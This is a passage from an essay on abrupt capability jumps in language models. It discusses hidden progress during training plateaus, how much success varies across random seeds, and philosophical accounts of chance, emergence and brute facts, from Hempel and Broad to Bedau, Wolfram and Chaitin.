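Difficulty seems to depend on the length of the input as well as the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, which is consistent with rows that use about half the bits being the hardest. But there are only 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32, and at that length the models almost always failed unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

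### Smooth loss and hidden progress

If a model learns in abrupt steps, why does its overall loss fall so smoothly? Michaud and colleagues proposed an answer, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out in a simple form. A model learns discrete units of skill, and unit i matters for a fraction p_i of its predictions. Then

loss ≈ the sum of p_i over the units not yet learned

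Suppose the model learns the most common units first, and the k-th most common one contributes to the loss in proportion to 1/k². After it has learned ten units, about 5.8% of the original loss is left, and after a hundred, 0.6%. Learning the next unit removes 0.006% of the original loss, even if the model learns it instantly. Nobody would notice this in the average loss, but on a test of that one skill the model goes from failure to success.

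If we call anything that jumps a unit, the theory explains nothing, so we need a way to identify the units independently. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) offers a method that breaks changes in the loss into components and groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways. In experiments with synthetic arithmetic and English text, the method revealed breakthroughs that the overall loss curve had hidden, and the researchers could interpret them as particular skills.

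Gradual changes inside a network may precede an abrupt jump in its ability. Researchers first studied this closely in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early and learns to handle new ones only much later. A standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Zhao describes how researchers could track components of the eventual solution inside the network before its performance on new sums jumped. A quantity that rises before the visible ability does is called a progress measure. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from their own case, in which the training loss itself falls suddenly.

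Still, Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found hidden progress there too. They trained small transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, but the share of attention on the right positions was climbing. Multiplying the attention weights at those positions by ten shortened the plateau, while multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it.

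As a control, they gave new models different finished parts from a fully trained one. The plateau disappeared when the new models had the finished attention pattern, but finished versions of other parts, such as the layers that process each token after attention, made little difference. So the benefit came from the attention pattern in particular, not from starting with just any trained part.

Progress measures are of limited use for forecasting. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers can typically derive such measures only after the ability has emerged. Gopalani and Hu knew which positions to watch because they had designed the task, but nobody knows what to measure for an ability that no model has yet shown.

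### Larger models

Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their models have fewer than a billion parameters, that the abilities they studied are elementary, and that more sophisticated abilities may work differently. Other work from 2026 partly addresses these limitations.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the Mary-and-John task in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters. Early in training, these models do worse than chance. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name to the repeated one on only 32% of prompts, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling. Dahiya and Blondin found that heads that copy a repeated name develop first and push the model towards "John", and that a head that suppresses the repeated name becomes effective later. They transplanted this later head's mature parameters into the early model. Across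 the three model sizes, this recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement made by the end of training, measured by the difference between the two names' raw scores.

Dahiya and Blondin chose the copying heads on one set of prompts and tested their influence on another, which avoids one weakness of the earlier experiment. They also examined nine further runs with a different seed, data order or set of starting parameters, and all nine showed the dip below chance. The rise that follows is therefore partly a recovery, but someone who tested only the last few checkpoints before success might think the ability came from nothing.

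Examining a finished model may not reveal how an ability first arose. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads in three models that each use about a billion parameters at a time. The heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, but many later stopped working as induction heads while others started. Of all the heads that worked as induction heads either early or at the end of training, only about a third did so at both times.

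*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to an open OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters. At the earliest checkpoint studied, both this model and a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family could already copy a repeated label from the prompt, and in both this depended on a group of sixteen heads. The larger model had mostly learned not to copy a label when none had recurred by 42 billion tokens of training, while the smaller one took until between 315 and 839 billion. The first checkpoint came too late to show how copying began.

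Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of a frontier model's jump. One obstacle is that outsiders rarely have the checkpoints, though the companies that train the models could do such work themselves. Patching also requires matching attention heads, which two checkpoints from one run have but two products from successive years may not.

Two Pythia models of different sizes do not either. So the patches directly explain only jumps during training. The link to model size is indirect, because larger models tend to reach the point of emergence earlier, so more of them reach it before training ends.

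The tasks in the small-model experiments also differ greatly from those in the headlines. Copying a string takes one token, whereas winning a game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a long series of moves and several abilities at once. A jump in such a score might come from gaining one ability whose absence had held back the others, or from modest improvements in many. The experiments show how researchers could find out which happened, but they don't make either explanation likely for Astra.

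### Where the next "why" begins

A Pythia model could copy the string at this checkpoint, but not at the one before, because its heads had learned the right attention patterns by then. This is a good explanation, and the patch supports it, but we can also ask why the heads hadn't learned those patterns much sooner.

Baherwani and colleagues found part of the answer in a second synthetic task, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and that of its two neighbours. The right pattern is equally simple for rows of any length, but longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers supplied the pattern, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. Using more possible rules or more cell colours hardly changed the plateau's length, as long as the task remained learnable.

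Zucchet and colleagues offer a theory of why length matters. In their simplest model, only one of T tokens is relevant, and the network must learn both to attend to that token and to use the information in it. At first the relevant token has a weight of just 1/T, so the network gets only a faint signal about how to use it. Until the network can use it, attending to it more closely brings little benefit. Each skill slowly improves the conditions for learning the other, and eventually both improve quickly. The plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to

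T × √d

where d is the number of values that represent each token. Doubling the length of the text should therefore double the wait, and simulations of the simple model agree closely. In a more realistic transformer, doubling the length multiplied the wait by about 1.7. Quadrupling d, which should double the wait, multiplied it by about six. The feedback loop seems to carry over to real transformers, but the exact law doesn't.

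How hard a sparse pattern is to learn depends on the architecture as well as the task. Baherwani and colleagues found that transformers with more heads learned both synthetic tasks better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. MLP-Mixer, which uses learned mixing weights instead of attention, learned the hidden-matrix task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the task with rows of cells.

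Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, attribute some of the suddenness to softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights. They analysed a network that learns to copy the previous token. With softmax, the network switches abruptly from one candidate attention pattern to another as the amount of training data grows, at about 300 examples in their main case. Without softmax, the copying pattern develops gradually. But Gopalani and Hu saw sudden drops in loss in networks without softmax, so softmax can't be necessary for every jump. The two results don't contradict each other, because Gopalani and Hu varied the length of training rather than the amount of data.

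For induction heads, researchers can even predict the date. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of training updates U before the heads form to the batch size B, which is the number of texts per update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each text:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, and with 512 texts it gives about 780. Predicted and observed times agreed closely for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

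That seems to conflict with the finding that larger models acquire abilities earlier. However, Aoyama and colleagues dated the formation of a head, whereas Baherwani and colleagues dated the first correct answer to a particular prompt. Perhaps larger models need less time to get from forming the head to answering correctly.

Zhao wants evidence for a mechanism to include an internal feature that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes it, another that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. So far researchers have mostly supplied these for different abilities in different models. Even all four for string copying might not explain why some of the ten smallest Pythia models learned it while others, with the same architecture and amount of training, never did. Context length, sparsity and batch size can't explain the difference, because they were the same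 for all ten.

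## The view that the timing of a jump is chance

The ten smallest Pythia runs differed only in their random seed, so the seed must have determined which of them learned to copy the string. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that such luck explains many jumps in plots of ability against model size. On their account, a run either learns an ability or fails to, and the probability of success changes gradually as models grow. Because researchers usually train only one model per size, this gradual change can look like a threshold.

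### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add long numbers. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model could pass only if its method of adding worked on longer numbers. To make this feasible, the researchers had the models write each answer backwards, starting from the units, and gave them hints about each digit's position. They trained 200 models of each size with different seeds. In one series they varied the number of layers from one to twelve, and in another the number of attention heads per layer.

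At many sizes, the scores of the 200 runs had a bimodal distribution, with one group of high scores and one of low scores. As the models grew, more of the runs fell into the high group. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from the low group to the high group at a particular size, and a researcher who trains a single model will probably get a score close to the most common one.

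Highly successful runs did appear suddenly. They first occurred at three layers, or at two heads per layer, and immediately formed a separate peak. In a second task, counting up from one number to another, every one-layer model failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on, however many heads it had. Zhao and colleagues infer that each task requires a minimum capacity. This size threshold may well have an ordinary explanation in the limits of what a small network can compute. But it is below the size at which most runs succeed, so someone who did only one run at each size would tend to overestimate it.

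The probability of success doesn't always rise with size, either. In the counting task, adding heads first made success less likely and then more likely, so the average score fell and then rose. Among successful runs, scores kept improving as heads were added.

Schaeffer and colleagues might suspect that all-or-nothing scoring created the two peaks. If accuracy per digit varied smoothly between seeds from 0.9 to 0.999, the formula p^L would give scores from 1.5% to 96% on forty-digit answers, and a single broad peak could become two. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues took the model's loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over all the problems. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, and the addition runs still formed two groups. In the counting task, the failing runs were more spread out, so the evidence there is weaker.

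### How single runs produce a threshold

Suppose that 2 of 10 seeds learn a task at one size and 9 of 10 at the next, and take these as the true probabilities. A researcher who trains one model of each size will get one of four results:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| fails | learns | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| learns | learns | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| fails | fails | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
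| learns | fails | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

In 72% of cases, the researcher sees the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and may conclude that the ability requires the larger size, even though one in five of the smaller models can learn it.

The rise from 20% to 90% is fairly steep, but a gentler one produces the same illusion. Suppose models of five sizes have success probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance of a clean jump, in which every model below some size fails and every model from that size up succeeds. The jump can fall in any of the four gaps between sizes, and two teams that each saw a clean jump would put it in different places 71% of the time. There is also a 41% chance that, in one set of runs, some model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why scores on some tasks go up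 and down as models grow.

They found both kinds of curve in their data. In the counting task, the runs with seed 93 stayed low and then jumped, while those with seed 205 improved almost in a straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights at two different sizes, so each point on a curve is a separate random draw. The runs with seed 93 jumped because their draws happened to come from the low group at first and the high group later, not because that seed tends to produce jumps.

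Estimating these probabilities takes many runs. If 2 runs out of 10 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. If 40 out of 200 succeed, the range narrows to about 15% to 26%. Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds per size, which was enough to show that runs differ but too few to show how the success rate changes with size.

### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

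When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero, well below the 25% that guessing would earn, because they didn't produce valid answers. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another reached 25% or more. Once the share passed 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The runs also formed separate groups by their loss on the test questions, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training data had one smooth peak, so the runs looked alike on the measure that developers usually watch.

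This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. All the runs started with most of their weights from one trained model, and the groups differed mainly in whether a run had relearned how to answer in the required format. A version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently at 10%, which fits the idea that larger models are more likely to succeed. However, the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size wasn't the only difference.

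In another experiment, transformers trained from scratch had to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training questions fitted two rules equally well. One was to move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct English, and the other was to move the first auxiliary verb. On sentences where the rules give different questions, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, and the random seed determined which rule they learned.

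### Three answers to "why did this run learn it?"

Two of the small models learned the task when eight others failed. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether events like each of these successes have explanations.

*Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (Hempel, 1968) treats an explanation as an argument. When the relevant law is only statistical, the facts and the law together must make the event highly probable, so that someone who knew them could have expected it. For example, we can explain Jones's quick recovery from a streptococcus infection by the fact that he took penicillin and the law that nearly everyone who takes it recovers quickly. By this standard, we can explain why a larger model learned the task, since its probability of doing so was 90%. We can also explain why eight small models failed, if their 80% probability of failing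 is high enough, but we can't explain why the other two succeeded.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, objected that Hempel's standard is arbitrary. With a truly random wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black, it would be odd if we could explain a red result but not a black one, since the same process produces both. Each individual red stop is also as improbable as the black one, so by Hempel's standard we could never explain why the wheel stopped exactly where it did.

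Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, attacked the standard from the other side, with events that are probable for the wrong reason. Someone takes vitamin C and recovers from a cold within a week, as nearly everyone does with or without vitamin C. The argument makes the recovery highly probable but cites something that made no difference. Salmon therefore asked for factors that change the probability. Factor C is statistically relevant to outcome B within a group A if

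P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Of the 20 models, ten small and ten larger, 11 learned the task, or 55%. Size is relevant because 20% of the small models learned it, compared with 90% of the larger ones. On Salmon's account, we can explain a small model's success by citing its size and these two rates, even though being small lowered its chance of success from 55% to 20%.

The same facts would also explain why the small model next to it failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that Salmon accepted this consequence but admitted that many people would find it strange. It also raises the possibility that statistical theories explain only the probabilities, not individual outcomes. That seems right for training runs. "It was a small model, and 20% of those learn the task" explains the rate, but not why this run succeeded rather than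 the one beside it.

Railton's own account goes furthest in accepting improbable events. His example is a uranium nucleus that decays within a certain short interval. Physics gives the probability of this as

1 − e^(−λt)

where t is the length of the interval and λ is a constant for that kind of uranium. For an interval of a few minutes the probability is minute. The explanation derives this law from the theory of the nucleus, states that this was such a nucleus, and adds that, by chance, it decayed. According to Railton there is nothing more to know. If there were a reason why this nucleus decayed and its neighbour didn't, the decay wouldn't have been a matter of chance.

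For the small model, this would give a satisfying answer: training had a 20% chance of producing the ability, and this time it did. But Railton confined his account to irreducibly random processes, writing that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance."

### What a seed fixes

Training isn't random in this sense. A seed is the starting point for a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed procedure that produces random-looking numbers but always produces the same ones from the same seed. Those numbers determine every random choice in the run, and each later step follows from them by arithmetic. Repeating a run with the same seed, code, data and machines should give nearly the same result.

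A repeated run may not give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a slightly different total from adding 0.2 and 0.3 first. When thousands of processors share a calculation, the order of the additions can depend on which processor finishes first, and tiny differences may grow over a long run. Engineers can remove much of this variation, but doing so makes the run slower.

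A 20% success rate therefore describes the whole set of seeds. Once its seed is chosen, an individual run is more or less bound to succeed or fail. Training also differs from radioactive decay in that a uranium nucleus has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however old it is, whereas a network changes throughout training and may be close to a breakthrough long before its score improves.

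Salmon described almost exactly this situation. Suppose a sequence of coin tosses comes out half heads and half tails, but someone is secretly switching between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one. The 50% describes the mixture, and no toss was ever uncertain once we know which coin was in play. Salmon proposed a measure of how much a probability hides in this way, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is four times the average squared difference between the overall probability and the probability each case has when we take all the relevant factors into account. If every seed is bound either to succeed or to fail, and a share p of them succeed, the measure comes to

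4 × p × (1 − p)

This is 0.64 for the small models and 0.36 for the larger ones. It reaches 1 when half the seeds succeed, so the seed matters most in the middle of the transition, where a plot with one run per size is likely to show its jump.

When we say that a model learned the task by chance, we mean that our description, "a model of this size, trained on this data", leaves out what determined the outcome. Hempel required an explanation to use the most specific description our knowledge allows. If we add the seed, the probability of success rises to nearly 100%, but the new premise is that runs with this seed succeed. That is hardly a law, and we know it only because we tried the seed.

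A researcher could draw the seed from a source of true randomness, such as radioactive decay. Railton's account would then apply and would explain the model's success in terms of chance. But the training would be the same, and people who want to know why the model learned to add would be just as dissatisfied. This suggests that their question was not about true randomness.

### Replaying the run

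If training is nearly deterministic, someone can replay a run and record every weight at every step. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, used the term "ideal explanatory text" for a complete account of how an event came about, with all its causes and laws. A recorded run with a full theory of training would come close to that ideal. Without the theory, the record is a list of billions of small adjustments, each following from the one before, and doesn't show which ones mattered.

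Railton showed why statistics remain useful even for a deterministic process. In classical physics, the earlier positions and velocities of a gas's molecules determine its exact state. But physicists explain why a gas settles into equilibrium by showing that nearly all starting positions lead there. The outcome therefore hardly depends on the details, which a complete history of one gas couldn't tell us. Historians may similarly argue that a world war would have come even if nobody had attacked the archduke in Sarajevo.

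We can use the success rate across seeds to judge how much learning an ability depended on chance. If 90% of runs learn it, the ability is fairly robust, and we can explain why the larger models learned it without mentioning any particular run. If only 20% do, success depended on details of the starting weights or the order of the data. We can't distinguish these cases by replaying one successful run, because its success looks equally inevitable in both.

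The lucky seeds may share some feature that would explain more than the success rate does without requiring a full replay. Baherwani and colleagues traced the difference in timing to when the attention heads learn the right pattern, but they didn't identify anything in the starting weights that predicts it. One could begin by varying the starting weights while keeping the data order fixed, then varying the data order while keeping the starting weights fixed. Dodge and colleagues did this in 2020 with models that had already had their main training and, according to Zhao and colleagues, concluded that the two contributed about equally. If a simple feature of the starting weights predicted success, part of what we now call chance would have a mechanism. If the lucky seeds can't be described more briefly than by listing them, calling the outcome chance leaves nothing out, and the search can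 stop.

### Models that developers train once

Frontier developers rarely repeat a full training run, since one run can occupy a large data centre for months. Nobody outside these companies knows how much their models would vary between seeds, and the companies may not know either. The experiments with small models don't settle the question. The larger models in them usually succeeded more reliably on any given task, which suggests that luck matters less as models grow. But there are always some tasks that a frontier model is only beginning to manage, and its success rate on those could be far from both zero and 100%.

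Luck is more likely to explain a jump on a single task than a jump in a broad index. Suppose an index covers 100 abilities and a model has an even chance of learning each one. The share it learns will typically vary by about 5 percentage points between seeds. With only ten abilities, it would vary by about 16. These figures assume that the abilities are independent. If many of them depend on a single skill that some seeds miss, the whole index could rise or fall with that skill.

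A developer could test this without a second full training run. It could continue training several times from a late checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and compare the results on each task. The copies would share most of their training, so the comparison would probably understate how much results vary between separate full runs.

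## The view that some jumps are brute facts

Suppose that all 200 small transformers of one size learn to add, that none of the 200 at the size just below do, and that the gap remains under every fair metric. Luck doesn't explain this jump, since other seeds would have given the same result. If researchers search for a mechanism for years and find nothing, they may blame their methods. They may also start to suspect that the jump is a brute fact, meaning that the ability simply appears at that size and there is no mechanism to find.

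Philosophers argued in the 1920s that nature contains many brute facts, and later work on computation made the idea more precise. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies it to neural networks. He writes that emergent phenomena in general have the status of "brute empirical facts", and he counts the abilities of language models among these phenomena. But he thinks these abilities have causes, and he doesn't say that any particular jump is brute. Anyone who wants to argue that one is has to rely on general arguments.

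### Natural piety

Havlík's phrase is about a century old. Alexander (1920), in *The Order of Qualities*, described the world as a series of levels, from motion through matter and life to mind. He held that a new quality appears when the processes on one level reach a certain complexity. Sufficiently complex chemical processes are alive, for example, and some living processes are conscious. Alexander wrote that some people would say we note such facts "under the compulsion of brute empirical fact", but he preferred to say that the investigator accepts them with "natural piety". He added that they have no explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander* counts him among the founders of British Emergentism, a movement whose members claimed that mind emerges from matter.

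He seems to conclude that the new quality has no explanation because we learn only from observation which arrangements have it, and because it doesn't appear in a description of the lower level. But this doesn't follow, since temperature doesn't appear in a list of the positions and speeds of a gas's molecules either, and the kinetic theory explains it.

Alexander was willing to ask how an arrangement came about. He wondered whether nature had tried many combinations of simple motions and kept certain types, in something like natural selection. But he thought that nobody could explain why a particular arrangement has its particular quality. The corresponding position about a neural network would be that training explains how the weights got their values, but nothing explains why a network with those weights can add.

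### Broad's archangel

C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), gave the view an exact definition. A property shared by every whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave alone and in other arrangements. Broad accepted that the parts and their arrangement fix the property. Silver and chlorine, combined in the right way, always make a substance that behaves like silver chloride, but that behaviour would still be emergent if nobody could have deduced it beforehand.

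To predict a whole from its parts, we need to know how the parts behave separately and how their effects combine. For example, if two taps share a pipe, each will probably deliver less water when both are on, so adding their separate flows may not give the combined flow. Physicists have found one simple law of combination for moving bodies that holds very widely, so someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will run from the arrangement of its springs and wheels. Chemists in 1925 had no comparable law, so they had to examine a sample of silver chloride to find out its properties.

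Broad used the term "trans-ordinal law" for a law that links one level of organisation to the next, and he regarded such a law as a statement of irreducible fact. Nobody can know the law before observing an example of it, but scientists can then use it for predictions and experiments like any other law.

Broad imagined a mathematical archangel, who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks, to separate emergence from the limits of human ability. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel can't predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. If chemistry is mechanistic, he can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, in what proportions, and that the gas dissolves readily in water. Even then, he can predict how ammonia changes the nose and nerves, but he can't know how it smells unless he smells it or asks someone.

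Broad wrote that nobody had found a general law of chemical combination, and he saw no reason why there had to be one. These premises make emergence possible but don't show that it occurs, and Broad didn't claim they did. He wrote that what looks like an emergent law may always reflect our ignorance of microscopic structure or our poor mathematics, except in the case of smells, colours and similar qualities.

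### What happened to the chemical examples

Broad thought it very probable that all atoms consist of the same charged particles in different arrangements. He conceded that if those particles also followed the same laws in every combination, the archangel could deduce the chemical behaviour of every compound. In 1927, two years after his book appeared, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate that two hydrogen atoms should bind. Their figures were rough, but later calculations agreed closely with experiment, and physicists came to explain chemical bonds in general with the same laws they used for single atoms. Silver chloride was no longer a plausible example of a substance whose properties have no explanation.

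Defenders of emergence sometimes reply that such derivations are less complete than textbooks suggest. For example, chemists often fix the positions of the atomic nuclei before they calculate the rest. Havlík makes a similar point about heat, and cites critics who deny that anyone has derived the laws of thermodynamics from the motion of molecules without help from experiments. But these gaps don't make chemistry a good example of emergence. If Broad's emergentist had been right, knowledge of electrons and nuclei would not help chemists predict the properties of a compound that nobody had examined, and it helps a great deal.

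Emergence is still a logical possibility, which is all Broad claimed for it. But the history of chemical bonding is a reason not to infer much from a failed search for an explanation. Chemists had failed to find a general law of combination because they lacked the right physics, and they could not have learned this from the failure itself.

Broad saw a practical advantage in assuming that a mechanism exists. The assumption makes scientists try their hardest to find one, and even if they fail, they will probably have learned many details they would otherwise have ignored. But he worried that it might also lead them to ignore or distort facts that don't fit.

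Scientists kept the word "emergence" but mostly dropped the claim about deduction. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom isn't. He adds that nobody has established whether this kind of novelty requires unpredictability or irreducibility. *Varieties of Emergence* calls the British notion strong emergence. Weak emergence, the more common notion in science, requires only that a phenomenon be unexpected given the lower-level principles.

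### The archangel and the network

Broad's archangel could deduce a network's ability to add, so the ability isn't emergent in Broad's sense. The parts here are artificial neurons, and the other arrangements include smaller networks. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total, in the same way in a small network as in a huge one. Given the weights and a question, the archangel can work out the answer without having seen a model of that size. Given the code, the data, the seed and the order in which the processors did their additions, he can work out the weights too. Broad's exception for smells doesn't apply, because a benchmark score depends only on the tokens the model produces.

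Havlík seems to deny this. He writes that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to start from a detailed description of what each neuron does and deduce the network's ability to generalise. But he also says that a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, which is all the archangel needs. The obstacles he describes, the network's size and its sensitivity to small changes, are serious for us but not for someone who can do any calculation.

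A defender of brute jumps might describe the model less fully, so that the archangel has less to calculate from. But Broad's laws hold for every whole of the same kind, and "models with 13 billion parameters can do arithmetic" is false of LaMDA, which needed 68 billion. If we add the architecture, data and amount of training to the description, and every random seed gives the same result, we may have a true law. The archangel could deduce this law too, by carrying out the training runs in his head.

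So no ability of a network is brute at the lowest level, but one could still be brute at the level at which people describe abilities. Perhaps no explanation of why a model of this size can add is much shorter than the whole computation.

### Facts that require a simulation

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau develops a version of this idea and illustrates it with cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one simple rule. He defines weak emergence more narrowly than unexpectedness. A property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from facts about the system's parts, but only by simulating the system.

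In the best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life, a live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Nobody knows how to get that number from the starting pattern without going through the steps. According to Havlík, Bedau thought that even the ideal calculator Laplace imagined would have to simulate such a system.

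Bedau assumes that the parts of a system and their rule determine everything it does, and that there is no shortcut for deriving some of the results. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that, since the definition depends on what someone can derive, weak emergence may be a fact about our knowledge rather than about the system. The objection is fair when a shortcut may exist but nobody has found it yet. If no shortcut exists, its absence is a fact about the system, just as the rule is.

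Stephen Wolfram has a related notion. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than the process itself takes. Two of the simple automata he has studied show the difference. Each turns one row of 0s and 1s into the next:

Rule 90: new cell = left XOR right

Rule 30: new cell = left XOR (self OR right)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. If the first row contains a single 1, a short formula gives any cell in the millionth row of Rule 90. Rule 30 looks only slightly more complicated, but its pattern seems partly random and nobody has published a similar formula for it. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether a substantial shortcut exists, so he regarded irreducibility as an open question even for a rule this simple.

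In 2024 he extended the idea to machine learning. He trained very simple systems, some of them much like cellular automata, by making random changes and keeping those that did not worsen performance. The systems learned their tasks, but he could not explain in human terms how they performed them. He argues, roughly, that most possible computations are complicated and have no short summary, and that training selects a computation only because it works, so the result will usually be complicated too.

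However, a computation that works on new cases must exploit some regularity. For example, there are about 10^80 pairs of forty-digit numbers, so a network that adds most of them correctly can't have stored the answers. People can often state a regularity briefly, so a short account of how the network adds is more likely than Wolfram's argument suggests. It isn't guaranteed, because a very messy calculation can also give the right sums.

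Wolfram also accepts that irreducible processes contain "pockets of reducibility", aspects that have shortcuts. Training appears to have such shortcuts, including Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form, but no comparable formula gives the individual weights at that point. A process can therefore be irreducible in its details but quite predictable in the one respect people ask about.

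The same distinction weakens Havlík's argument from sensitivity. He cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can affect a network as much as redrawing all its starting weights. That is good reason to doubt that anyone will find a shortcut to the final weights. But redrawing the starting weights amounts to changing the seed, and at sizes where 90% of seeds succeed, a new draw will usually produce the same ability with different weights.

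### Facts with no shorter account

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin studied the length of descriptions rather than the number of steps. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = length of the shortest program that prints x

A very short program can print a million 0s, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can have such a program.

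Chaitin treats a scientific theory as a program that prints the data, and he counts it as an explanation only if it is shorter than the data. He took this condition from Leibniz, who observed that some curve passes through any scatter of ink dots, so finding one means little unless it is simple. By this standard, an incompressible string has no explanation, and Chaitin concluded that some mathematical facts are true for no reason simpler than the facts themselves.

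A single threshold is too small for this test. If an ability could have appeared at any of 1,024 model sizes, specifying the size takes ten bits, and almost any rule that predicts it will be longer than that. The test makes more sense for a whole table of thresholds, which takes 1,000 bits for a hundred abilities. Suppose a rule about the number of steps in each task takes 300 bits to state and narrows every threshold down to four sizes. Picking the right size then takes two more bits per ability, for a total of 500 bits, half the length of the table. If no rule shortens the description, Chaitin would say the table has no explanation.

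Description length alone is the wrong test of whether a fact about networks is brute. Suppose that 20% of seeds produce a small model that can add. A list showing which of a million seeds succeed would take about 720,000 bits. A program that generates the sums, trains all the models and tests them would print the same list and could well be shorter. If so, the list is compressible, but recovering it from the program requires training a million models.

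The defender of brute jumps needs a definition that limits both the length of an account and the time it takes to use. On this definition, a pattern of thresholds is brute if no account of it is both much shorter than the table listing the thresholds and much quicker to use than training and testing the models.

### What would make a threshold brute

"Arithmetic appears at 13 billion parameters" can't be a brute fact because it isn't a definite fact. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between the last two sizes. The size at which we say the ability appeared therefore depends on the pass mark and on which sizes OpenAI chose to train, neither of which is mysterious.

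The threshold would also have to stay in the same place when the random seed changes, since otherwise we could attribute its position to chance. And no account in terms of attention patterns, the task or the training text could predict it with less computation than training the models takes. The same would have to hold for accounts that use concepts nobody has thought of yet. Chemists could not have given a short account of the bonding in silver chloride before physicists developed quantum mechanics. Someone who calls a threshold brute is claiming that no future theory will provide a similar explanation for it.

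Krakauer and colleagues use the word "emergence" for something close to the opposite of bruteness. In their sense, a system has emergent properties only if a shorter, higher-level description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. Engineers, for example, can use bulk quantities to predict how water flows, without following each molecule. A sudden jump in performance isn't enough, so they wouldn't call it emergence if a program started to work only when its final control loop was in place. If researchers found the higher-level description of an ability, they could use it to explain the ability at the level people care about, so an ability that is emergent in this sense would not be brute at that level. Broad's emergent properties, by contrast, depend on irreducible laws.

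Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of order. Quartz responds electrically to pressure because of simple interactions among its atoms, whereas a language model takes in a great deal of structure from its training text. This makes brute abilities less likely in language models, because the text is an obvious place to look for an explanation. The text is less helpful for explaining why an ability appears only above a certain model size, since smaller models may have trained on the same text.

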